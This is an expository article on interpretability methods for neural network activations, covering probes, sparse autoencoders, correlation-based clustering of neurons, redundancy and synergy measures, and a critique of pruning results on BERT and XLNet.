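# Pruning redundant features and selecting sparse subsets when interpreting neural network activations

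## Units, probes and the case for thinning them out

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, record these numbers and try to work out what they represent. There are usually too many to read one by one. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, produces 9,984 activations for every word it processes, and many of them rise and fall together.

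Analysts often thin out the units by grouping those whose activations correlate, keeping one from each group, and using a statistical procedure to pick the few that best predict some label, such as whether a film review is positive. Statisticians have long done the same with other datasets that have many variables, such as gene-expression data, to get a good prediction or a short list of variables worth a closer look. But interpretability researchers usually want to explain how the network works, and it is much less obvious that thinning preserves the information they need for that.

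### What researchers measure

The recorded activations form a table called the activation matrix, with one row per input (or per token, which is a word or piece of a word) and one column per unit. A unit is any single activation that the analyst records. BERT-base has 13 layers of 768 neurons each, counting its input embeddings as a layer, so a newspaper corpus of 44,000 tokens gives a table of 44,000 rows and 9,984 columns.

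A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being French or a verb being in the past tense. In the simplest case, one neuron responds to one feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call such a neuron monosemantic, and call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature can also lie along a direction, which is a fixed set of weights across many units. Take a layer of three units with activations 1, 2 and 5, and a feature whose direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The strength of the feature is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2.2, which can't be read from either of the first two units alone.

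The leading explanation for why a network would spread a feature out like this is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart, although reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, early-layer neurons that each respond to many unrelated word sequences can together single out the phrase "social security". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to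 have its own.

The columns' location in the network also matters. Inside a transformer's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. The residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such operation, and one could rotate its axes without changing the computation. Dropping columns from a residual-stream matrix therefore makes less sense than dropping MLP neurons, because the columns are a somewhat arbitrary choice.

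Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better columns. An SAE is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The encoder determines when the latent fires, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For example, a latent for Arabic text, which early SAE work found, stays at zero on English tokens. If it fires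 at strength 3 on an Arabic token, it adds three times its direction to the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the distinction between a measured latent and the property it is supposed to track.

To find out whether activations contain a given feature, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. A probe for verb tense takes a weighted sum of the units at each verb and outputs the probability that the verb is in the past tense. If the probe does well on verbs outside its training data, the activations carry information about tense.

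To compare two units $x$ and $y$ with each other, researchers mostly use the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between two units runs from −1 to 1. If one unit takes the values 2, 0, 3, 0 on the tokens "le", "the", "chat" and "cat", and another takes the values 4, 0, 6, 0, their correlation is exactly 1. The second unit's values are twice as large, but correlation does not depend on the units' scale or baseline.

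Probes and correlations only observe a network, whereas ablation changes it. The researcher sets a unit to zero, or to its average value, and checks how the output changes. If a unit seems to track French, one can ablate it on French text and check whether the network gets worse at predicting the next word. Barez and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour.

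### Group, then select

In the usual procedure, the analyst collects activations on a few thousand inputs or more, computes the correlation between every pair of units, clusters the highly correlated ones, and keeps one unit from each cluster. The analyst then fits a sparse regression that predicts the label from the remaining units and sets most of their coefficients to exactly zero. The analyst interprets the units with nonzero coefficients, typically by reading the inputs on which each one is most active.

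Statisticians pruned correlated features by clustering them before interpretability researchers did. Reid and Tibshirani (2015), in *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes*, cluster the correlated columns of a data table and keep the column from each cluster that is most strongly associated with the outcome. They then fit LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, applied a similar method to the neurons of two language models, BERT and XLNet, but kept a random neuron from each cluster. Random selection is safe only if the members of a cluster can replace one another, whereas selection based on the outcome offers some protection if they cannot.

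Recent work often uses only part of the procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) illustrates the grouping step well. Of 384 SAE latents, it set aside 125 that fired on fewer than 0.5% of 106,360 driving scenes and one that fired on more than half. It then linked any two of the remaining 258 whose on-off patterns correlated above 0.35. Clusters are chains of these links, so two latents can share a cluster without correlating much with each other. A correlation of 0.35 is also not very strong, since one latent then accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the other (0.35 squared). That does little harm when the aim is to describe whole clusters, as it is in this paper, but it would be a weak basis for discarding latents.

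*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) selects SAE latents using a labelled set of texts. After some filtering, it standardises the activations and keeps the latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, trying cut-offs from 16 to 256 latents. It then ranks these using a logistic regression with a LASSO-type penalty. The ranking uses both coefficient size and each latent's median position across the fits, because the coefficients are biased and change with the number of latents included.

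### The case for thinning

The simplest argument for thinning out units is that it saves reading time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend SAEs for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance, but note in *Position* that an SAE has too many latents to explain by hand. Researchers now use language models to write the descriptions, but someone still has to check whether they fit. Grouping units helps here in a way that sparse regression alone does not. Reid and Tibshirani complain that LASSO selects a set of predictive variables but gives no information about the ones it leaves out. An analyst who knows the cluster behind each chosen unit can at least see which units it represents.

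Testing many latents can also produce chance findings. If a researcher tests 32,000 latents against a sentiment label and counts anything with p < 0.05 as a discovery, about 1,600 would pass even if none had any connection with sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found "responses" in a dead fish, shows the effect in an untrained BERT model with random weights. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the model and correlates summaries of each layer's activations with the sentiment label. Some of the correlations are nominally significant, but none remain so after a standard correction for multiple tests.

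Thinning makes the correction for multiple tests milder but does not replace it. Cutting 32,000 latents to 500 representatives lowers the expected number of chance findings from 1,600 to 25, but that is still 5% of the tests. The Bonferroni method divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so a real effect has to clear a threshold of 1 in 10,000 after thinning, compared with 1 in 640,000 before. This benefit holds only if the thinning does not use the label. Reid and Tibshirani point out that clustering that ignores the outcome needs no adjustment afterwards, while choosing representatives by their association with the outcome does, and they derive adjusted p-values for that case. Screening latents by the gap between class averages uses the label, so it amounts to testing all of them.

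*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) builds the correction into the selection. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and generated a synthetic "knockoff" of each one, which mimics its correlations with the other latents but has no connection of its own with the label. A sparse logistic regression was then fitted to all 1,024 latents and knockoffs on 4,096 film-review sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 129 latents whose coefficients exceeded those of their knockoffs by enough to meet a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The guarantee depends on a Gaussian approximation to the latents, which is a strong assumption for quantities that are often exactly zero, and the result comes from one small model with one random seed. A latent can also fail the test because there are too few data or because another latent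 already supplies the same signal, so Enkhbayar goes too far in reading the other 383 as noise or spurious correlation.

The remaining argument concerns the regression. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more columns than rows, and strongly correlated columns cause problems even when there are enough rows. If two columns are identical, the coefficient pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all give the same predictions, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. LASSO selects one member of a highly correlated set more or less at random. Dalvi and colleagues add that classifiers on very long vectors are cumbersome to train and may do worse when labelled examples are scarce.

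Reid and Tibshirani illustrate the benefit with a simulated dataset of 50 rows and 100 columns. The columns form ten groups of ten, with correlations of 0.5 inside each group, and only three columns truly affect the outcome. Plain LASSO selected seven columns, while LASSO on cluster representatives selected four and gave visibly narrower confidence intervals. Both selections included the three true columns. However, this is only one dataset, and its design favors the method because the three true columns are in different groups. If two of them had shared a group, keeping one representative would have discarded the other.

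### Four premises

None of this yet licenses a statement about how the network works. To get from a table of correlations to such a statement, the procedure needs an argument with four premises:

1. Strongly correlated units carry the same information.
2. Units with the same information are interchangeable, so any one of them can stand in for the rest.
3. A small subset that predicts the label as well as the whole set therefore loses nothing.
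4. The units that the regression keeps are the ones the network uses.

Dalvi and colleagues explicitly infer shared information from correlation, writing that a high absolute correlation implies that two neurons encode "very similar information and therefore are redundant". They choose a representative from each cluster at random, which presupposes that the cluster's members are interchangeable. They also come close to the third premise, because they conclude from unchanged accuracy that the reduced set has filtered out redundant neurons. Their definition of redundancy is narrow, however. Two neurons are redundant if they serve the same purpose for transfer learning, that is, for training a classifier on a model's activations to do another task. Checking accuracy is enough for someone who only wants a classifier that takes little compute. When the goal is to explain the network, "loses nothing"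 is a much larger claim, since accuracy on sentiment labels doesn't measure whether a unit that carries verb tense has been lost.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe restricted to a few neurons lacks the capacity to memorise incidental correlations, so it shows more reliably whether the network represents a feature explicitly and uses it downstream. They claim only an improvement over unrestricted probes, and they call for follow-up analysis before drawing firm conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more sceptical, drawing on earlier work on probing to argue that probes detect information the network encodes but may not use.

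## What it means for two units to be redundant

The first two premises, that correlated units carry the same information and can replace one another, are claims about redundancy. Researchers use that word in several senses, and two units can easily be redundant in one sense but not another. Dalvi and colleagues count a neuron as redundant if it is very similar to another neuron or irrelevant to the task at hand. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) measures redundancy among SAE latents by the average absolute cosine between their decoder directions, which does not depend on when the latents fire.

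### Four meanings

Someone who calls a unit redundant could mean any of the following:

1. It has the same activation pattern as another unit, so the two rise and fall together across inputs.
2. It writes the same direction as another unit, so both add the same vector, up to scale, to what later layers read.
3. It has the same effect on the output as another unit, so removing either one changes the output in the same way.
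4. It is dispensable given all the other units, because it adds no information about the label to what they already provide.

Whether two units share an activation pattern depends on the inputs. In a collection of English and French news, a unit for French and a unit for any language other than English could have identical activations. Their activations would differ only if the collection included an article in a third language, such as German.

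The direction a unit writes is a property of its weights, so it doesn't depend on the inputs. This is the decoder direction for an SAE latent, and the vector of output weights that carry the activation into the residual stream for an MLP neuron.

Whether a unit is dispensable depends on the label and on the whole set of other units. A unit $x$ is dispensable for a label $y$ if $p(y \mid x, \text{rest}) = p(y \mid \text{rest})$, which statisticians call conditional independence. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes the same idea using the Markov blanket, a set of other variables that makes a given variable unnecessary. A unit can be dispensable without closely resembling any other unit. Suppose units a and b are independent with equal variance, and a third unit c = a + b. Any two of them determine the third, even though a and b are uncorrelated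 and c has a correlation of only 0.71 with each. The analyst can therefore drop any one of the three, but only one, whereas grouping units by correlation with a cut-off of 0.8 would keep them all.

### Measuring direction, activation and effect

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give formulas for three of these relations. They use them to compare latents from different SAEs of the same layer, but the formulas work equally well for two latents of one SAE. Let $z_j$ be the activation of latent $j$, $d_j$ its decoder direction scaled to length 1, $h$ the activation vector that the SAE reconstructs, and $F$ the rest of the network, which turns $h$ into an output such as a score for every possible next token. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

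$$\Delta_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h)$$

The decoder, activation and causal similarities of latents $j$ and $k$ are then

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \frac{E[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{E[z_j^2]\,E[z_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{E[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k]}{\sqrt{E\lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2\;E\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}}$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs. All three are cosines, so none can exceed 1. Activation similarity resembles the Pearson correlation, except that it does not subtract the means. This matters little for latents that are zero on almost every token, but it matters a lot for units with a large baseline. Two units that hover around 10, with unrelated fluctuations of variance 1, have an activation similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of zero. Causal similarity ignores size, so it is 1 even if one latent's effect is always ten times the other's.

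Decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples in which the latents reconstruct the activations exactly. In the first, a feature varies in strength along a single direction. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, another fires when it is above 2, and both write the same direction. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same input. In the second, two perpendicular directions are always present at equal strength, and each latent writes one of them. The latents always fire together at equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0 because the directions are perpendicular.

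Something close to both cases occurs in trained SAEs. A 2023 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two latents with similar directions that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. One fires on single digits and the other on the remaining characters. The authors suspect that the directions are similar because the two latents predict roughly the same next tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls it "feature sharding" when latents with nearly the same direction divide up the inputs in this way.

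Neel Nanda reported the opposite case in a comment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, after replicating the 2023 study on another small model. More than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder weights, and 95% of them fired together on one input, but their decoder weights differed. An analyst who kept only one of these latents would know when the whole group fires but would lose most of its output.

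Causal similarity connects the other two measures when the rest of the network is linear, meaning that $F$ multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix $J$ and perhaps adds a constant. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-z_j J d_j$. The activations separate from the directions when one takes the average, which gives

$$s_{\text{caus}} = s_{\text{act}} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k)$$

If two latents have an activation similarity of 0.9 and the cosine on the right is 0.5, their causal similarity is 0.45. Causal similarity can never be larger than activation similarity. The two latents that divide a feature by its strength are never active on the same input, so their causal similarity is zero, even though both push the output in the same direction when they fire. This is because the measure compares the effects of removing each latent from the same input, and removing an inactive latent has no effect.

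The cosine in the formula compares directions after $J$ has acted on them, and $J$ can greatly change the angle between them. Perpendicular directions can have identical effects, for example if the output depends only on the sum of the two coordinates they write to, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and one latent writes $u + 0.1v$ while the other writes $u - 0.1v$, each rescaled to length 1. Their decoder similarity is 0.98. If later layers ignore $u$, only the $+0.1v$ and $-0.1v$ parts affect the output, and the cosine becomes −1. An analyst who merged these latents because their decoder directions are similar would be combining units that push the output in opposite directions.

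Real networks are nonlinear after the layer that the SAE reads, so the formula gives only the first-order effect, which is accurate for small changes. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error under smoothness assumptions, and the bound grows with how strongly the latents fire and how much $F$ curves between the original and ablated activations. Checking the curvature only at the starting point can miss this error. For example, $F(x) = x + Kx^3$ has no curvature at $x = 0$, but removing an activation of 1 there lowers the output by $1 + K$ instead of the predicted 1. For strongly firing latents, it is safer to carry out the ablations than to rely on the formula.

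### Copies, noisy copies and differences

Correlation grouping is a way to infer units' other properties from their activations alone. How well this works depends on why the units correlate.

Suppose two units, a and b, have the same activation on every input. Guyon and Elisseeff call perfectly correlated variables "truly redundant" because adding the second provides no new information. That is true of a and b, so a probe does equally well with either. But the units may still have different output weights, such as (1, 0) for a and (−1, 2) for b. When both fire at strength 3, they add (3, 0) and (−3, 6), which sum to (0, 6). Someone who kept only a would conclude that the network is pushing along the first coordinate, when the pair pushes only along the second. Deleting b without changing the network would require adding its output weights to those of a.

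Noisy copies are probably a more realistic case. Let s be a feature with variance 1 that two units track with independent noise:

$$a = s + e_1, \qquad b = s + e_2, \qquad \text{Var}(e_1) = \text{Var}(e_2) = 0.25$$

Each unit has a variance of 1.25, with 1 from the shared signal s and 0.25 from independent noise, so the correlation between the two units is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A regression on one unit explains 80% of the variance in s. Averaging the two units halves the noise variance to 0.125, so the average explains 1/1.125, or 89%. The average of ten such units would explain 98%.

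Here the units are interchangeable in that neither is better than the other, so choosing a representative at random, as Dalvi and colleagues did, is no worse than choosing one carefully. However, the second premise also requires that one unit can stand in for the rest, and one noisy copy can't fully replace an average of the copies. This loss hardly matters when checking whether the network represents s at all, but it matters more when measuring how precisely it does so or identifying which units a later layer reads.

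The difference code is much worse for pruning. Suppose that s is how positive a film review is, and e is a faint, independent signal for sarcasm:

$$a = s + e, \qquad b = s - e, \qquad \text{Var}(s) = 1, \quad \text{Var}(e) = 0.01$$

The correlation between a and b is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98, far higher than for the noisy copies. Either unit alone explains 99% of the variance in the sentiment signal s but only about 1% of the variance in the sarcasm signal e, so keeping just one unit preserves nearly all of the sentiment signal and loses almost all of the sarcasm signal. With both units, e is exactly (a − b)/2. A correlation cut-off of 0.9 would merge this pair and keep the noisy copies separate, which is the reverse of what an analyst would want.

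A strict correlation cut-off limits how much variance pruning can discard. If two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, their difference accounts for a share (1 − r)/2 of the pair's total variance, which is 1% at r = 0.98. But variance is a poor guide to importance, because later layers can amplify small signals. A neuron in the next layer with weights of 5 on a and −5 on b receives 5a − 5b = 10e, which has a variance of 1, as much as s. LASSO also tends to miss such a pair, because its penalty discourages the large opposing coefficients the pair requires.

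One argument for pruning is that such a code is fragile. If each unit also carried unrelated variation with a variance of 0.01, the two together would explain only 67% of the variance in e, and with a variance of 0.1 they would explain 17%. This is a good reason to doubt that networks store much in the small differences between a few neurons that also respond to many other things, but a weaker one when many pairs carry the same difference, because their noise averages out as it does for noisy copies. The correlation matrix isn't enough to tell whether two units are redundant, because a pair with a correlation of 0.98 could be a difference code or two noisy copies with very little noise.

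### Variables that help each other

Statisticians working on feature selection ran into these problems well before interpretability researchers did. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrated them with small two-class problems with two variables. In the simplest, the class averages are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each variable has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variables look redundant because they separate the classes equally well. But a threshold on one variable classifies 84% of cases correctly, while a threshold on their average classifies 92% correctly, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √2.

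Guyon and Elisseeff then let the noise in the two variables correlate. If the correlation is perfect and positive, the second variable adds nothing. If it is strongly negative, summing the variables nearly cancels the noise, and the classes separate almost perfectly. They conclude that very high correlation, positive or negative, "does not mean absence of variable complementarity".

The conclusion is right, but in their main example the two variables are strongly correlated only within each class, at about −0.99. Across the whole dataset the correlation is close to zero, because both variables have higher averages in the same class, which offsets the negative correlation. As they point out, moving the class averages closer together strengthens the overall correlation. With averages at (−0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.3), it is about −0.83. One variable then classifies 62% of cases correctly, and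 the two together classify almost all of them. Since Dalvi and colleagues cluster on absolute correlation, a pair like this could well end up in one cluster.

A variable that is useless alone can also be useful in combination with another. Suppose a polysemantic neuron a responds equally to sarcasm and to exclamation marks, neuron b responds only to exclamation marks, and the two features are unrelated. Neuron b carries no information about sarcasm by itself, and a explains half of the variance in sarcasm, but a − b recovers sarcasm exactly. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) describes such a variable as helping to decode the information in another. Screening latents by the gap between class averages, as *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* does, would drop a latent that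 behaved like b.

These examples show that correlated or apparently useless variables can matter, which is enough to refute the first two premises as general rules. Because the examples are constructed, they can't tell us how often such variables matter in a neural network.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information theory offers a way to state what these pairs have in common. The mutual information $I(Y; X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two variables provide about a third into four parts. Each variable can provide unique information, which the other lacks. The two can provide redundant information, which is available from either one. They can also provide synergistic information,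 which is available only from both together:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both copies of a coin flip $Y$, they provide one bit of redundant information about $Y$ and nothing else. The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of the reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and that one unit fires on "not" and another on "bad". A review is negative if exactly one of the units fires. Half of the reviews with "not" are negative, and so are half of those without it, so the first unit alone provides zero bits about sentiment. The same is true of the second, but together they provide the full bit. The two units are also uncorrelated, and no linear probe on them alone can separate the classes. In the difference code,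 by contrast, a linear probe can recover $e$ once it has both units.

Redundancy in this sense is always relative to a particular target. In the difference code, the same two units are largely redundant about sentiment and almost entirely synergistic about sarcasm, so a grouping made without labels can't be safe for every feature someone might later look for.

The decomposition also clarifies what dispensability requires. As Wollstadt and colleagues explain, the information that $X_2$ adds once one already has $X_1$ is

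$$I(Y; X_2 \mid X_1) = \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

If $X_1$ stands for all the other units, then $X_2$ is dispensable only if both terms are zero. The formula does not include the amount of redundant information, so the fact that two units share a lot of information is not enough to justify dropping one.

Redundancy and synergy can occur in the same pair. Williams and Beer give an abstract example, restated here with languages. A text is equally likely to be in French, German or English, one unit fires only on French, and another fires only on German. Each unit provides 0.92 bits about the language. By their measure, 0.58 of these bits are redundant, since either unit always rules out at least one of the three languages, and 0.33 are unique to each unit. Another 0.33 bits are synergistic, because recognising English takes both units. An older measure, co-information, gives only redundancy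 minus synergy, which is 0.25 bits here. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that researchers who relied on co-information traditionally treated redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive.

Ordinary mutual information supplies too few equations to determine all four parts, so their sizes depend on how one of them is defined. Wollstadt and colleagues list several competing definitions, and the resulting values can differ a lot. For example, when the target is the pair of results from two independent coin flips, the measure that Williams and Beer proposed gives one bit of redundancy, because each coin provides one bit about every outcome. The measure that Wollstadt and colleagues use gives zero bits, which seems more sensible, since neither coin reveals anything about the other. Dispensability avoids this problem because it depends on the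 sum of unique and synergistic information, which ordinary information theory determines.

Wollstadt and colleagues point out that finding the best subset of N variables means checking all 2^N subsets, which is infeasible even for small N, let alone for a whole network. They recommend adding variables one at a time, each time choosing the one that provides the most information beyond those already selected. This accounts for synergy with the selected variables, but it can miss both halves of an exclusive-or pair, because neither looks useful until the other is in the set.

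Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They recorded the size of each head's output over 100 generated tokens and applied a time-series version of the decomposition to these recordings. In several families of language models, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic and heads in the early and late layers mostly redundant. This pattern was absent early in training. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

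This fits the idea that a network can lose redundant parts with little harm, but the evidence is indirect. The ranking largely follows depth, so the experiment also compares middle layers with early and late ones. Redundancy should protect a network against losing one copy, but this experiment disturbed a quarter of the heads at once, so the redundant heads may matter less for mathematics. Also, the size of a head's output is a single number, so two heads' outputs can grow and shrink together while pointing in different directions.

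*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that findings of synergy in language models reflect only pairwise interactions, because a full decomposition over all units is intractable. Pairwise measurements can miss synergy among three or more units. For example, suppose three independent units each fire half the time, and a label is 1 when an odd number of them fire and 0 otherwise. Any two of the units provide zero bits about the label, while all three together provide one bit.

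## Grouping units by correlation

Correlation grouping also works from pairs of units, using their pairwise correlations to form clusters. The resulting clusters depend a lot on choices that papers often mention only briefly.

### The algorithm

Dalvi and colleagues use the following version:

1. Record the activations of all N units on a sample of text and compute the Pearson correlation r between every pair. For BERT-base's 9,984 neurons, that is about 50 million pairs.
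2. Convert each correlation into a distance, 1 − |r|, so that perfectly correlated units are at distance 0 and uncorrelated units at distance 1.
3. Start with every unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. The distance between clusters A and B is the average over all pairs with one unit in each:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{x \in A}\sum_{y \in B}\left(1-|r_{xy}|\right)$$

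4. Stop when the two closest clusters are further apart than a chosen cut-off.
5. Keep one random unit from each cluster.

The averaging rule in step 3 is called average linkage. Suppose |r| is 0.9 between units a and b, 0.6 between a and c, and 0.2 between b and c. The algorithm first merges a and b, which are at distance 0.1. The distance from this pair to c is the average of 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, c joins the cluster, although b and c share only 4% of their variance (0.2 squared). If b is then randomly picked to represent the cluster, almost all the information in c is lost.

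Other linkage rules treat c differently. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between members, here 0.4, so clusters can grow into long chains. The self-driving study built its clusters of SAE latents from chains of links, which amounts to single linkage. Complete linkage uses the largest distance, here 0.8, and would leave c out. Dalvi and colleagues say their cut-off controls the maximum distance between any two members of a cluster, but only complete linkage guarantees this. They also tried two quite different clustering methods, k-means and DBSCAN, and noticed no real difference in the clusters, so the choice may matter less in practice than in this example.

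Using the absolute value of r clusters units with strong negative correlations together, just as it does units with strong positive ones. This suits a linear probe, which can flip a unit's sign with a negative coefficient, but it can mislead someone interpreting the units. If half of a corpus is French and half is English, a unit that fires only on French and one that fires only on English have a correlation of −1 and are at distance 0. An analyst who keeps only the French unit would label the cluster "French", which is wrong for the English unit.

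The clusters also depend on the text, because neurons activate differently on different text. At a cut-off of 0.7, Dalvi and colleagues kept 792 BERT neurons for part-of-speech tagging but 2,315 for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The two tasks use different text, and the entailment activations come from a version of BERT that the researchers had trained further on that task.

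A group can be represented by a randomly chosen unit, the group mean, or the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variance). A single unit is a real part of the network, so an analyst can read and ablate it, but the mean and the first principal component retain more of the group's variance. In a group of ten units with equal variance and pairwise correlations of 0.3, one unit explains all of its own variance and 9% of each other unit's, or 18% of the total, while the mean explains 37%. With correlations of 0.9, one unit explains 83% and the mean explains 91%, so the choice matters most for loosely correlated groups. If the clustering ignores the sign of correlations, the mean can lose information because a unit and its negative average to zero. The first principal component adjusts the signs automatically, but it gives more weight to units with large variance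 unless the analyst standardises them first.

These methods take a lot of computation on larger models, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) clusters neurons from all layers of models with up to 7 billion parameters. It uses k-means to reduce the neurons to 10,000 group centres before running the slower clustering methods in its comparison.

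### BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues tested the neurons they kept on eleven tasks. Four involved labelling words, such as tagging parts of speech, and seven involved sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging sentiment. For each task, they compared a logistic regression trained on the kept neurons with one trained on all 9,984.

Their best-known result is that a cut-off of 0.7 removes 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with little or no loss of accuracy. BERT's average score fell from 88.3% to 88.2%, and XLNet's rose from 87.8% to 88.5%. However, the 92% is based on only the four word-labelling tasks, while the average scores cover all eleven. Across all eleven, XLNet keeps about 1,515 neurons on average, an 85% reduction, the same as for BERT.

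A cut-off of 0.7 sounds strict, but it is a distance, not a correlation. It permits merging two clusters whose average |r| is only about 0.3, and units with that correlation share 9% of their variance. The paper's appendix also gives results for other cut-offs, which are more informative than the headline. These are the averages for BERT:

| Cut-off | Lowest average correlation for a merge | Variance shared at that correlation | Neurons kept | Neurons removed | Average score |
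|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 9,984 | 0% | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% | 8,072 | 19% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 49% | 4,935 | 51% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2,800 | 72% | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 9% | 1,488 | 85% | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4% | 1,050 | 89% | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 659 | 93% | 72.5% |

Only the 19% of neurons removed at the strictest cut-off can reasonably be called near-copies, and even they might affect later layers differently. The other neurons removed at a cut-off of 0.7 are more loosely related to the ones that are kept.

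Unchanged probe accuracy is weak evidence that the removed neurons were copies of those kept. At the loosest cut-off, 0.9, clusters can merge even if their members are nearly unrelated, sharing about 1% of their variance. Yet the 443 neurons that remain for part-of-speech tagging still give 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for the full set. But sentiment accuracy falls from 90.5% to 56.5% at the same cut-off, which is not much better than guessing.

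So the result shows that a subset of neurons is enough for these probes, but the other neurons may not have been duplicates. This limitation matters mostly for people who cite the paper as evidence about mechanism, since Dalvi and colleagues define redundancy only in terms of transfer learning.

For the four word-labelling tasks, between 789 and 795 of BERT's neurons remain at a cut-off of 0.7, and between 748 and 764 at 0.8. These counts are close to the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT. The "neurons" here are the outputs of whole layers, so they are coordinates of the residual stream, and each layer mostly passes its input along with some additions. Many clusters may therefore consist of one coordinate at successive layers, which would explain much of the redundancy. Dalvi and colleagues don't test this, but they find that about 95% of clusters at a cut-off of 0.3 stay within the same layer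 or neighbouring layers.

If that guess is right, taking one layer should work about as well as clustering, and it does. In the paper's layer-by-layer results, BERT's sixth layer alone matches or slightly beats the clustered neurons on all four word-labelling tasks. The last layer alone matches or beats them on six of the seven sentence tasks, with fewer than half as many neurons on average. One can therefore remove 92% of the neurons without computing any correlations.

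### From clusters to a short list

Clustering leaves hundreds or thousands of neurons, so Dalvi and colleagues add a selection step that uses the labels. They train a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, which combines LASSO's penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients, and rank the neurons by their weights. They then train new classifiers on more and more of the top neurons (10, 20, 30 and so on) until accuracy is close enough to that of the full set.

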